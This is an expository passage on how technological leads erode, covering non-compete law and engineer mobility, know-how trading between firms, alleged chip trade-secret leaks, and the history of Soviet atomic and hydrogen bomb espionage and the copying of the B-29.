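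In a survey of 1,029 members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, nearly half said an employer had asked them to sign a non-compete. The usual term was one or two years. Most American courts enforce a non-compete only if it is "reasonable", and Hyde, a legal scholar, writes that a vaguer legal standard is hard to imagine. Firms may therefore choose a term that they think a judge will accept, rather than one that matches how long their know-how stays valuable. The usual term is nonetheless close to the year or so that Mansfield's firms thought rivals needed to learn how a new product worked.

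A non-compete also stops people from using skills they had before they joined. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition. One of them, who had a doctorate and 20 years in the field, estimated that her last employer had added perhaps 2 percent to what she knew. After leaving, she ended up doing data entry because of the non-compete she had signed. About a quarter of those who signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry. None of them had been sued, but they left because they thought they might be.

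### Know-how that leaves by telephone

Engineers can also pass on know-how without changing jobs, as those at the steel minimills did. Von Hippel explains when a firm profits from allowing this. Suppose two rivals each have a useful piece of know-how that the other lacks. Let R be what a piece of know-how earns a firm when its rival also has it, and ΔR the extra it earns when the rival does not.

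- If both firms keep quiet, each earns R + ΔR.
- If both share, each has two pieces of know-how and earns 2R.
- If only one shares, it earns R and the other earns 2R + ΔR.

Two firms each earn more by sharing know-how than by keeping quiet when R is larger than ΔR. If R is $100,000 and ΔR is $30,000, each firm earns $200,000 by sharing and $130,000 by keeping quiet. If ΔR is instead $250,000, each earns $350,000 by keeping quiet and still only $200,000 by sharing. In the first case, a firm could make $230,000 by taking its rival's know-how and giving nothing back, but the rival would probably refuse to help next time, so trading depends on both firms expecting to need each other again.

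Von Hippel argues that firms gain little extra profit (ΔR) from keeping most know-how from rivals, because any competent engineer could work it out with enough time and money. In one of his examples, a maker of waferboard (a wood product similar to plywood) had a machine that kept jamming. Competitors who had already solved the problem told the firm how to prevent jams by controlling the moisture in the wood. Without their help, the firm could have found the solution itself or kept clearing the machine by hand.

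Know-how becomes worth guarding when a rival has no time to rediscover it. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchange most know-how freely. When a competition for an important government contract approaches, they stop sharing anything that might affect who wins, and they start again after the award. If this is typical, engineers are least willing to share know-how when delaying a rival by a few months would matter most.

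Know-how trading also varies between industries, though the evidence is anecdotal. In von Hippel's pilot interviews, it seemed rare or absent among powdered-metal fabricators and producers of the enzyme klenow. Quanex, the one steel firm in his sample that did not trade, said secrecy was normal among makers of specialty steel. Schrader's later survey, which included specialty steel firms, makes that claim doubtful.

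Refusing to talk may not be enough to keep a process secret. Equipment suppliers visit steel mills to sell, repair and advise, and von Hippel found that they are expert at noticing modifications and quick to tell others about them. Quanex allowed no plant visits and felt this protected its know-how.

### Following engineers from firm to firm

The best-known attempt to link the movement of engineers to the movement of knowledge is *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999). Almeida and Kogut traced the patents that cited important semiconductor inventions and followed major patent holders as they moved between firms. If engineers carry knowledge with them and mostly change jobs without moving house, citations should cluster near the original invention in places where job changes are common.

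But chip firms cluster, so many citations would come from nearby even if knowledge spread evenly. Almeida's doctoral thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, addresses this with a case-control method, which generally matches each patent that cites an invention with a similar patent that does not. If 30 percent of the citing patents come from the same region as the invention, but 10 percent of the matched ones do, the extra 20 points suggest that being nearby helped.

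Almeida and Kogut found such clustering only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and they link it to engineers moving between local firms. The thesis found no sign of it in Japan or Europe. So a chip firm's secrets probably spread to its neighbours faster in some places than in others, even though the technology is the same.

The thesis also found that knowledge of chip design spreads locally but knowledge of chip fabrication does not. Fabrication know-how may rarely leave the firm, or it may reach distant firms as easily as nearby ones, for example through equipment suppliers who serve the whole industry. Citations cannot distinguish between these explanations, and much of the know-how needed to run a chip factory never appears in a patent.

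A small flow of people can reach many firms. *Is mobility of labour a channel for spillovers from multinationals* follows workers in Norwegian manufacturing during the 1990s. On average, about 1 percent of workers at multinationals moved each year to firms that weren't multinationals. But by 2000, 45 percent of those non-multinational firms employed somebody with experience at a multinational. These workers earned over 3 percent more than their new colleagues, and their effect on output was consistent with their having brought knowledge. Multinationals may also have hired better workers in the first place, which would explain at least some of the higher pay.

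If employees can sell what they learn to the next employer, they may accept less pay while they are learning it. Møen (2005) tested this idea on wages in *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?* and found that technical staff in firms that do a lot of research earn less early in their careers than they otherwise would, and more later.

For example, suppose an engineer accepts $5,000 a year less for four years and then earns $3,000 a year more for the next ten. She has paid $20,000 for knowledge that brings her $30,000. Her first employer loses the know-how when she leaves, but her lower wages have already compensated it in part. Møen's result therefore casts doubt on the assumption that every departure is an uncompensated loss to the employer. The lower wages do not affect how fast the know-how reaches a rival, and they can cover only what employer and employee both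 expected her to learn, not a great discovery that a junior engineer happens to witness.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

States that enforce non-competes differ from states that do not in many other ways, so comparing them proves little. Michigan offers better evidence because it changed its law by accident. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but in March 1985 the legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed several old statutes, including the one that contained the ban. "We backed our way into it," recalled Louis Rabaut, a Michigan lawyer who wrote about the change at the time. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis do not mention non-competes.

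In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming compared inventors in Michigan, where a 1985 law made non-competes enforceable, with inventors in states that still did not enforce them. If job changes then fell in Michigan relative to those states, the law was probably responsible, because national trends should have affected both groups.

In a draft of the study, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan or in one of ten comparison states before the reform. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They found 27,478 job changes, or 0.28 per inventor.

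Mobility among Michigan inventors fell by 8.1 percent relative to the comparison states, according to Marx and Fleming, so about 92 of every 100 job changes that would otherwise have occurred still happened. The draft gives a larger fall of 19.8 percent for inventors outside the car industry, which still leaves about four-fifths of their moves. The overall fall is probably smaller partly because car-industry inventors in Michigan became more mobile over the same period.

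The effect was stronger for the employees firms probably most fear losing. Marx and Fleming report that Michigan inventors with highly specialised skills became twice as likely to stay with their employers. A programmer who leaves a speech recognition company can work in banking, but most of the obvious employers for a speech scientist are competitors.

Job changes in Michigan levelled off in the 1980s while they kept rising elsewhere, so the fall was relative. Michigan's job changes then jumped in the late 1990s, which Rabaut attributes to judges who "got sick of noncompetes". On a scale from 1 (no enforcement) to 10, he rated Michigan 1 before the reform, 8 immediately after it, and between 4 and 6 later.

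The patent records also give only a rough date for each move. If an inventor patents at one firm in 1987 and at another in 1989, the move happened sometime between the two, and a short job in that interval would not appear. Nor do the records show whether the inventor resigned or was laid off. These gaps should affect Michigan and the other states alike, so they do little harm to the comparison, but they make it impossible to say how soon after a move the new employer benefited.

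The study counts people rather than secrets, but other research suggests that knowledge followed a similar pattern. Marx and Fleming report that Jasjit Singh and Marx found knowledge spread less in states that enforce non-competes.

Some of the know-how leaves the state instead. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that Michigan's reform drove inventors to states that do not enforce non-competes, especially those inventors who collaborated more and whose work had more impact. Marx and Fleming say the result holds even without moves to California, so Silicon Valley's growth can't explain it. Other know-how may go unused. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals in Michigan became more likely to switch industries after the reform, and that those who switched earned less.

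Either outcome would satisfy a firm worried only about local competitors. But a government trying to keep a technology in the country might not want its best engineers to have a reason to leave.

### Did California's law make Silicon Valley?

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argues that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley pull ahead of Route 128, the technology district outside Boston that was also successful. AnnaLee Saxenian had explained Silicon Valley's lead by culture, since engineers in California changed jobs constantly while those around Boston tended to stay with one company. Gilson thinks the law came first. California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century, while Massachusetts enforced them. He argues that people can send written information anywhere, but tacit knowledge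 moves best with the person who has it.

In his account, the ban also solved a problem that firms could not have solved alone. Every firm in a district may gain if engineers move freely between firms, but each would still prefer to keep its own engineers while hiring from the others. California's law stopped all of them from doing so. The legislators did not intend this effect. The rule dates from the new state's efforts to combine Spanish, Mexican and English law into one legal system.

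Critics reply that Californian firms had other ways to keep people and secrets, such as long contracts, deferred pay and lawsuits over trade secrets and patents. In 2017, for example, Google sued Uber over self-driving technology that it said a leading engineer had taken when he left. The judge ordered him off the related work while the case continued, and Uber settled for about $245 million. Critics also point out that engineers around Boston changed jobs and founded companies too, and that the rise of the personal computer may explain Silicon Valley's success better than the law does. Boston's decline was also fairly short.

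Some of the later evidence supports Gilson. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found more job-hopping in California's computer industry than elsewhere, but cautioned that they had no direct evidence the law was the cause. Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson found that venture capital produced fewer patents, new firms and jobs in states that enforce non-competes than in states that don't. Their result holds when California is excluded, which makes it more convincing than a comparison of two famous districts. The ban probably helped know-how spread in Silicon Valley, but it is much less certain that it decided the contest with Boston.

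Gilson doubted that other regions could repeat California's success just by copying its ban on non-compete agreements. Where firms gain little from each other's knowledge, such a ban might mainly discourage them from inventing.

Later studies of that trade-off disagree about research spending. Mark Garmaise, whose work Marx and Fleming review, found that listed companies spent less on research where non-competes were easier to enforce. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that stricter enforcement increases such spending but reduces the number of patents. They argue that the drop reflects a real loss of innovation rather than firms patenting less because they feel safer keeping inventions secret. They also found that stricter enforcement limits inventors' movement between jobs, which agrees with the evidence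 from Michigan.

### Stronger trade-secret law

A state can also protect employers by strengthening trade-secret law. Beginning around 1980, most American states adopted versions of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that clarified and generally strengthened the protection of trade secrets. In *Law and Innovation* (2017), the economist Ivan Png used the different adoption dates to study the law's effects. He found that stronger protection was associated with more research spending among larger companies and those in high-technology industries. That suggests firms expected the law to help them, but it doesn't show that their secrets lasted longer.

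Some courts went further and accepted the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets a judge keep someone out of a new job, even without a non-compete, if the person could hardly do it without using the old employer's secrets. In the best-known case, decided in 1995, a court kept a PepsiCo manager from starting work at Quaker Oats for about five months, until the plans he knew about had lost much of their value. Gilson warned that judges could use the doctrine to impose non-competes through trade-secret law, and so remove California's advantage.

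Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, compared inventors in states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine with inventors elsewhere. Innovation suffered where courts adopted it. The results fitted better with inventors having less reason to impress other employers. The paper found no support for the explanation that inventors who move less combine fewer ideas. The effects of laws that restrict job moves are therefore not always evidence about leaks.

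The federal trade-secret law of 2016 limits the doctrine. It does not let a judge stop someone from taking a job merely because of what the person knows.

Rules on non-competes still vary by state. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on most non-competes in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. California, North Dakota and Oklahoma have long refused to enforce most non-competes against employees, and Minnesota banned new ones in 2023. Florida, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 allowing terms of up to four years for some highly paid staff.

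*The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) found that stricter enforcement of noncompete agreements lowers earnings and job mobility, and also affects workers in other states.

### Two chip cases

Criminal cases provide some of the dates missing from the statistics, but only for leaks that somebody noticed. Much of what follows comes from prosecutors' allegations.

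In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the process for making a generation of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. The prosecutors say that the process went from Samsung to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese manufacturer founded in 2016, and that CXMT recruited former Samsung staff. They say that one of them, before leaving Samsung, copied out several hundred process steps by hand, which leaves no download for a security department to find.

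Samsung began mass production of this generation of memory in 2016, and the prosecutors say CXMT did so in 2023. By those dates, Samsung led by about seven years, even though CXMT had both the recipe and people who had used it. CXMT probably spent much of that time building a plant, buying machines and making the process work on them. The notes may have saved it years of trials, but nobody knows how long it would have taken without them.

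The other case concerns the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its 2-nanometre process, the most advanced it had. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former employees. One had left for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chip-making equipment. The prosecutors say he then got confidential details of the process from the other two, who were still at TSMC. He allegedly wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would choose them for its 2-nanometre production lines. In December, the prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

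If the charges are right, details of the process leaked before TSMC had begun mass production. But Tokyo Electron does not make chips, so it could have used the details to sell better etching machines but not to compete with TSMC. TSMC's lead would have shrunk only if the details had reached another chipmaker, and Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that its employee passed them to anyone else.

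## Why did the Soviet atomic bomb come four years after the American one?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. It had begun a full-scale effort only after Hiroshima, and then needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Very little of the gap came from waiting for the secret to leak. A Soviet agent had handed over a detailed description of the American bomb before Trinity, and the first Soviet bomb copied it.

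### What had leaked by the end of 1945

The first important leak came from Britain. In July 1941, the MAUD committee of British physicists reported that a bomb was feasible, would need about 25 pounds of uranium highly enriched in the rare isotope uranium-235, and would take about two to three years. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that the report reached Moscow that October through the British spy John Cairncross. President Roosevelt's science adviser told him about it the same month.

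The Soviet leadership did nothing with the British report for about a year. German armies were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. In September 1942, Stalin ordered a small research project. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led it, saw the report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

By July 1943, Kurchatov had analysed 237 reports from the United States, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), which draws on Russian publications. The reports included 29 on uranium-graphite reactors, 29 on enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, and 14 on plutonium and neptunium.

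The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist physicist who had settled in England and moved to America with a British group in 1944. The Manhattan Project tried to give each worker only part of the secret, but Fuchs worked in the theoretical department at Los Alamos and helped to design the bomb. He told the Soviets that some atoms in reactor-made plutonium split spontaneously and release neutrons. The Soviets could not have measured this themselves because they had no suitable plutonium to test. The simplest kind of bomb uses a gun to fire one piece of material into another, but these neutrons would set off plutonium too early. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides at once.

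Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb in June 1945, according to a review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet bomb designer, later wrote that his scientists received the material in the second half of that year.

Two other spies at Los Alamos passed on information about implosion. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, first contacted the Soviets in late 1944, and David Greenglass, a machinist, gave them sketches of parts. Having several sources was useful because Kurchatov worried that the material might have been fabricated to mislead him. Soviet agents also reported that the Americans would test the bomb on 10 July, six days before the actual test.

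The American government published some of the rest in August 1945 in the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that described methods of producing bomb material but not implosion. The Soviets had a translation by the end of the year. Shamberg says the report led them to choose gaseous diffusion as their main way of enriching uranium.

Stalin had known about the American project for years, but he made his own a top priority only after Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked. In May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov had asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, and Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed a thousand people at most. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash programme with almost unlimited powers. By 1951, it employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction.

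The equation from the glassmaker example shows where the 49 months came from, if the count starts with the British report of July 1941 and each side's first test marks the moment when it had the bomb:

49 = 3 (leak lag) + 46 (wait before starting) + 48 (imitation time) + 0 (time to draw level) − 48 (the holder's own development time)

The report took 3 months to reach Moscow. The crash programme began 46 months after that and took 48 months, as long as the Western allies had needed to get from the report to Trinity. On this count, the delay came from the Soviets' later start.

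The clock could instead start in February 1943, when the Soviet government formally set up the project. That would cut the wait to 16 months and raise imitation time to 78. August 1945 seems the better choice, because Kurchatov's laboratory still had only 25 scientists in April 1944. The zero also understates how far behind the Soviets were. They had matched one American test, but in 1953 they had only about 100 nuclear charges, compared with 1,169 for the United States.

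### Uranium, reactors and plutonium

In August 1945, the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. That April, its uranium mines employed 565 people, and donkeys carried some of the ore along mountain paths. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had bought most of the world's known supply, and American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that the Soviets were about to occupy.

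Soviet scientists searching Germany found 100 tons of uranium that the Americans had missed. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said this saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. In 1946, prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1949, the Soviets were getting 979 tons of uranium a year from eastern Europe and 200 tons from their own mines in Central Asia, where miners had to dig about 2,000 tons of ore for each ton of uranium.

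The reactor also needed about 400 tons of extremely pure graphite, and the factory that made the graphite had to replace all its equipment. Kurchatov achieved a chain reaction on 25 December 1946, four years after Enrico Fermi did so in Chicago. The table compares the two countries' progress from then on.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 | 49 |
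| First large plutonium-producing reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 | 45 |
| First plutonium bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 |

The Soviets were 49 months behind the Americans both in starting their first reactor and in testing their first bomb. They had the American design throughout the time between these two events but did not narrow the gap. Without the design, they might well have fallen further behind, because their industry was smaller and the war had wrecked much of it.

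Making plutonium required an enormous complex, which about 45,000 people, mostly prisoners, built in the Urals. It contained the reactor, a chemical plant to extract the plutonium, and a workshop to turn it into metal. Only about 0.01 percent of the uranium from the reactor came out as plutonium. To get 5 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, the chemical plant had to dissolve 50 tons of highly radioactive uranium in about 580 tons of nitric acid.

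The reactor broke down repeatedly. Shamberg reports that it closed for major repairs from January to March 1949, while Holloway says it was out of action for a year. The shorter stoppage fits the other dates better. The chemical plant delivered its first product in February 1949, and the workshop made its first 8.7 grams of metal in April. The two halves of the bomb's core were ready in early August, and the test followed later that month.

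The designers had finished before that. They had solved all the design problems by January 1949, and spent the next seven months testing components.

Enriched uranium took even longer, although it was one of the subjects the Soviets had the most information on. Kurchatov had 29 secret reports on gaseous diffusion by mid-1943 and the Smyth Report two years later. Engineers still had to develop filters with about a million pores per square centimetre and make some 7,000 machines run without interruption. When the plant started up in 1948, machines failed, the gas decomposed, and almost no enriched uranium came out. Beria gave the staff three months to fix it and told them to prepare for prison if they failed. Even then, the plant reached only 75 percent uranium-235, and the bomb designers wanted 94 percent. According to Holloway, the Soviets got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If they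 had got it sooner, he says, their first bomb would have been the simpler gun type.

The Soviet project fell behind its own schedule. Kurchatov, who had full access to the stolen documents, first promised a bomb for 1947, underestimating the work by about two years. In early 1948, the government admitted that "unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties" had delayed the main components, and moved the deadline to March 1949.

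### How much time did the spies save?

By most estimates, spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had speeded up the Soviet bomb by "between one and two years" (Wanganui Chronicle, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, 1950). Dean knew what Fuchs had given away, but he couldn't have known much about the Soviet schedule. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified American documents, also puts the saving at a year or two, citing Holloway's book. Shamberg says that, according to several publications, the American design saved a year.

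These figures may refer to different things. Finishing the design a year sooner did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by a year, because the plutonium was not ready until August 1949. Suppose that without Fuchs the designers had needed 18 more months, finishing in July 1950 instead of January 1949. If they could have tested components along the way, the bomb would have come 11 months later than it did. If they had needed seven months of testing after finishing the design, it would have come 18 months later.

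The warning about spontaneous fission may have been the most useful single piece of intelligence. Los Alamos gave up on a plutonium gun in the summer of 1944 and then needed about a year of intense work to make implosion succeed. Without the warning, the Soviets might not have discovered the problem until 1947, when their first reactor gave them plutonium to study. However, two Soviet physicists had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, so their colleagues would probably have checked plutonium for it early on.

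Using stolen information also took work. Khariton's team had to check everything, because nobody could be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. Kurchatov could show the documents to very few people, so most of the scientists worked out the details themselves. Some attributed what he had learned from the documents to intuition, and most learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design.

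Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without spies, but more slowly. It had a strong group of physicists, two of whom calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. That was close to the British figure, although they had started from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, one of the physicists behind the British project. In the American Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, young physicists designed a bomb without access to secrets, which also suggests that a capable team could have managed the design.

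The second Soviet bomb gives some idea of how long the Soviet Union might have taken to build a bomb without copying the American design. Soviet scientists started experiments on their own design in the spring of 1948 and tested it on 24 September 1951. According to Khariton and his colleague Yurii Smirnov, it was nearly half the weight of the copy of the American bomb and twice as powerful. They also say that work on the copy had delayed the Soviet design.

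If the Soviets had relied on their own design from the beginning, they might therefore have tested it before September 1951, in which case the stolen design saved them less than 25 months. But the designers of the second bomb knew how the American bomb worked, had seen a copy explode, and could use tested components. Without those advantages, they could have taken longer, or they might have settled for a cruder bomb that was ready sooner.

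Khariton and Kurchatov chose the American design because it was proven and they were under pressure to be quick. Failure would have been dangerous for them, and Stalin did not fully trust his scientists to produce a bomb of their own. Part of what the spies provided was therefore certainty that the design would work, and it is hard to estimate how many months that saved.

It seems plausible that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, although the evidence is weaker than the figure's frequent repetition suggests. If so, perfect American secrecy would have extended the lead from about four years to five or six. Kurchatov estimated that the 100 tons of uranium from Germany saved a year on the first reactor, as much as some authors credit to the stolen design.

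### Why most forecasts were too late

Few people in the West expected a Soviet bomb by 1949. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, collects the forecasts that American scientists, officials and politicians made at the time, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's. The table lists the main forecasts.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Implied date |
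| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy | 1960–1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
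| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | At least 4 years | 1952 or later |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

Seitz and Bethe's forecast was off by about two years, and Groves's was off by three to sixteen. Groves had more secret information than anyone else on the list. Gordin notes that forecasters with more access generally gave later dates, and one reason was uranium. Unlike most outsiders, Groves knew that he controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply. But prospectors had hardly looked for uranium before the war, because it had few uses, and it turned out to be plentiful.

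Groves was right that uranium and heavy industry would hold the Soviets back more than physics would. According to Gordin, Groves didn't account for Stalin's power to force a ruined economy to put the bomb first. Groves also seems to have made no allowance for spies, although he knew more than other forecasters about Soviet penetration of his project.

The CIA's analysts made a similar mistake about uranium, despite evidence that should have corrected it. From early 1947, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts set this aside because prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had only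 about 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. The production figures in Shamberg imply that they obtained nearly 4,000 tons from 1946 to 1950.

In June 1947, CIA analysts calculated that the Soviets could have a bomb by January 1950, a few months after the actual Soviet test. They assumed that the Soviets had at best just started a small reactor like Fermi's and would then match the American pace. But Kurchatov's reactor had been running since December 1946, and Stalin had kept it secret. Fermi's chain reaction came 957 days before the Trinity test, and 957 days after Kurchatov's was 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. So close a match is partly luck, but the method was sound and the error lay mostly in the starting date. The analysts considered January 1950 the earliest possible date, however, and over the following year they moved their most probable date to mid-1953.

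They repeated that date five days before the Soviet test and, according to Burr, again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after it.

Gordin adds that forecasters seldom said whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. "Five years" therefore sounded like a consensus even though people meant different things by it, and some kept saying five years as time passed. The CIA's estimates are an example. In 1946, the earliest date in its range was about three and a half years away, and in mid-1948 its most probable date was still five years away.

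### Britain had the people but took longer

Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, more than seven years after Trinity and three years after the Soviet Union. About two dozen members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. One of them, William Penney, led the British bomb project, and another, Fuchs, ran theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, until his arrest in 1950. Britain therefore had people who had helped design the American bomb, while the Soviet Union had to rely on what such people wrote down.

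Britain tested its bomb later than the Soviet Union partly because it started later. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation in August 1946, and British ministers decided to build a bomb only in January 1947, about 17 months after Stalin launched his crash programme. Britain then took 69 months from decision to test, compared with 48 for the Soviet Union, which accounts for the other 20 months or so of the delay.

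British scientists knew a lot about designing the bomb but much less about making plutonium, because the Americans had kept them away from the production reactors at Hanford. Britain's first large plutonium reactor started only in October 1950, more than two years after the Soviet one. Britain also spent far less than the Soviet Union and had no prison labour. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, but Britain's experienced bomb designers clearly did not make up for its late reactor and smaller effort.

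### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviets took less time to match the American hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light elements and uses a fission bomb to start the reaction. The United States tested its first large one, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. The size of the gap depends on which Soviet test one compares with it:

- On 12 August 1953, nine months later, the Soviets tested a bomb with a yield of 400 kilotons. It was small enough to carry, whereas Mike was the size of a two-storey house, but Mike was about 25 times as powerful and the Soviet design could not be scaled up without limit.
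- In November 1955, 37 months after Mike, they tested a 1.6-megaton bomb that used the same basic principle as the American one. This is the fairer comparison.

American scientists disagreed about how much the Soviets had learned from Fuchs about the hydrogen bomb. He had attended a conference at Los Alamos in 1946 on an early design by Edward Teller, which used a fission bomb to ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In May 1952, Hans Bethe argued that this information was nearly worthless because calculations in 1950 had shown every important point of the early programme to be wrong, and that a country relying on it would fail too. Teller replied that modifying the early ideas could lead to the right one. He also feared that Fuchs had revealed radiation implosion, in which radiation from the fission bomb compresses the fusion fuel. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had made this the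 basis of a workable design in the spring of 1951.

Russian archives have mostly supported Bethe. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* summarises the findings of German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist with access to the archives. Intelligence from the United States first got the Soviets interested in a hydrogen bomb, but they worked on Teller's early design until 1954 without success. Teller was right that Fuchs had passed on the idea of radiation implosion, though Fuchs later denied doing so to the FBI. But in the late 1940s neither the Soviets nor Teller saw how to use it.

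The Soviets also ran something like an experiment on the value of the stolen information. In 1948, they set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb. Yakov Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's report and spent years on a design that could not work. Igor Tamm's group did not receive the report, but one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, proposed the design that worked in 1953, which alternated layers of fusion fuel and uranium. The comparison is weak evidence, because there were only two groups and Zeldovich's later helped to develop Sakharov's design.

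Soviet scientists probably rediscovered the principle of the 1955 bomb themselves. Shortly before the test, Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it, but that the power of recent American tests suggested the Americans had. They would not have needed to guess if the idea had been stolen. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the rediscovery was not wholly independent, because the Soviets were reacting to American progress. They had learned from fallout samples of an American test in March 1954 that a very powerful hydrogen bomb was possible, but not how to build one.

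By this time, the Soviets had uranium, reactors and a weapons laboratory, and Stalin ordered work on the hydrogen bomb within a month of President Truman's announcement in January 1950 that America would build one. But they lacked the right idea, which Teller and Ulam found in about March 1951 and the Soviets found in early 1954. Each country then took roughly 20 months to test a bomb based on it, so nearly all of the three-year American lead came from having the idea first. Fuchs could not pass it on because he had left Los Alamos in 1946, five years before Teller and Ulam found it.

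## When do stolen designs and captured hardware fail to close the gap?

Stolen designs and captured hardware help most when the rival's factories can already make nearly everything in them. A rival that must first develop new materials and manufacturing methods can remain behind for decades, even with the original to study.

The United States and the Soviet Union finished within about five years of each other in some of their best-known weapons and space races, though the Soviet Union never matched the American Moon landing of 1969. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) tabulates several of these races, including those for satellites, long-range missiles and missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The table below gives dates for these three and for human spaceflight.

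| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-range flight of an intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Multiple-warhead missiles in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |

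Dates like these cannot show how much spying or copying helped. The Soviet Union was first in three of the four races, and both countries had been developing rockets since the 1940s. Two countries doing the same work at the same time will finish close together even if neither learns from the other.

The gaps also depend on which events one compares. The first Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth, while the first American in space made a 15-minute flight that did not reach orbit. An American reached orbit only in February 1962, ten months after the Soviet flight. For long-range missiles, the choice of event even changes which country came first. The Soviet Union flew one first, but the United States probably had some ready for use slightly before the Soviets did, in the autumn of 1959.

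Both governments badly wanted to win these races, so the gaps may be unusually short. Cases where a rival had the original to work from are better evidence of how much such help matters.

### A bomber and a missile that the Soviets copied

Three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944. The Soviet Union interned them because it was still neutral in the war against Japan. In June 1945, Stalin ordered the Tupolev design bureau to copy the B-29. The bureau was already working on its own heavy bomber, but that project was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*.

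Soviet engineers took one B-29 apart, measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and made 40,000 detailed drawings. CBS News reports that 900 factories and research institutes took part, and that people worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, under threat of exile to Siberia if they failed.

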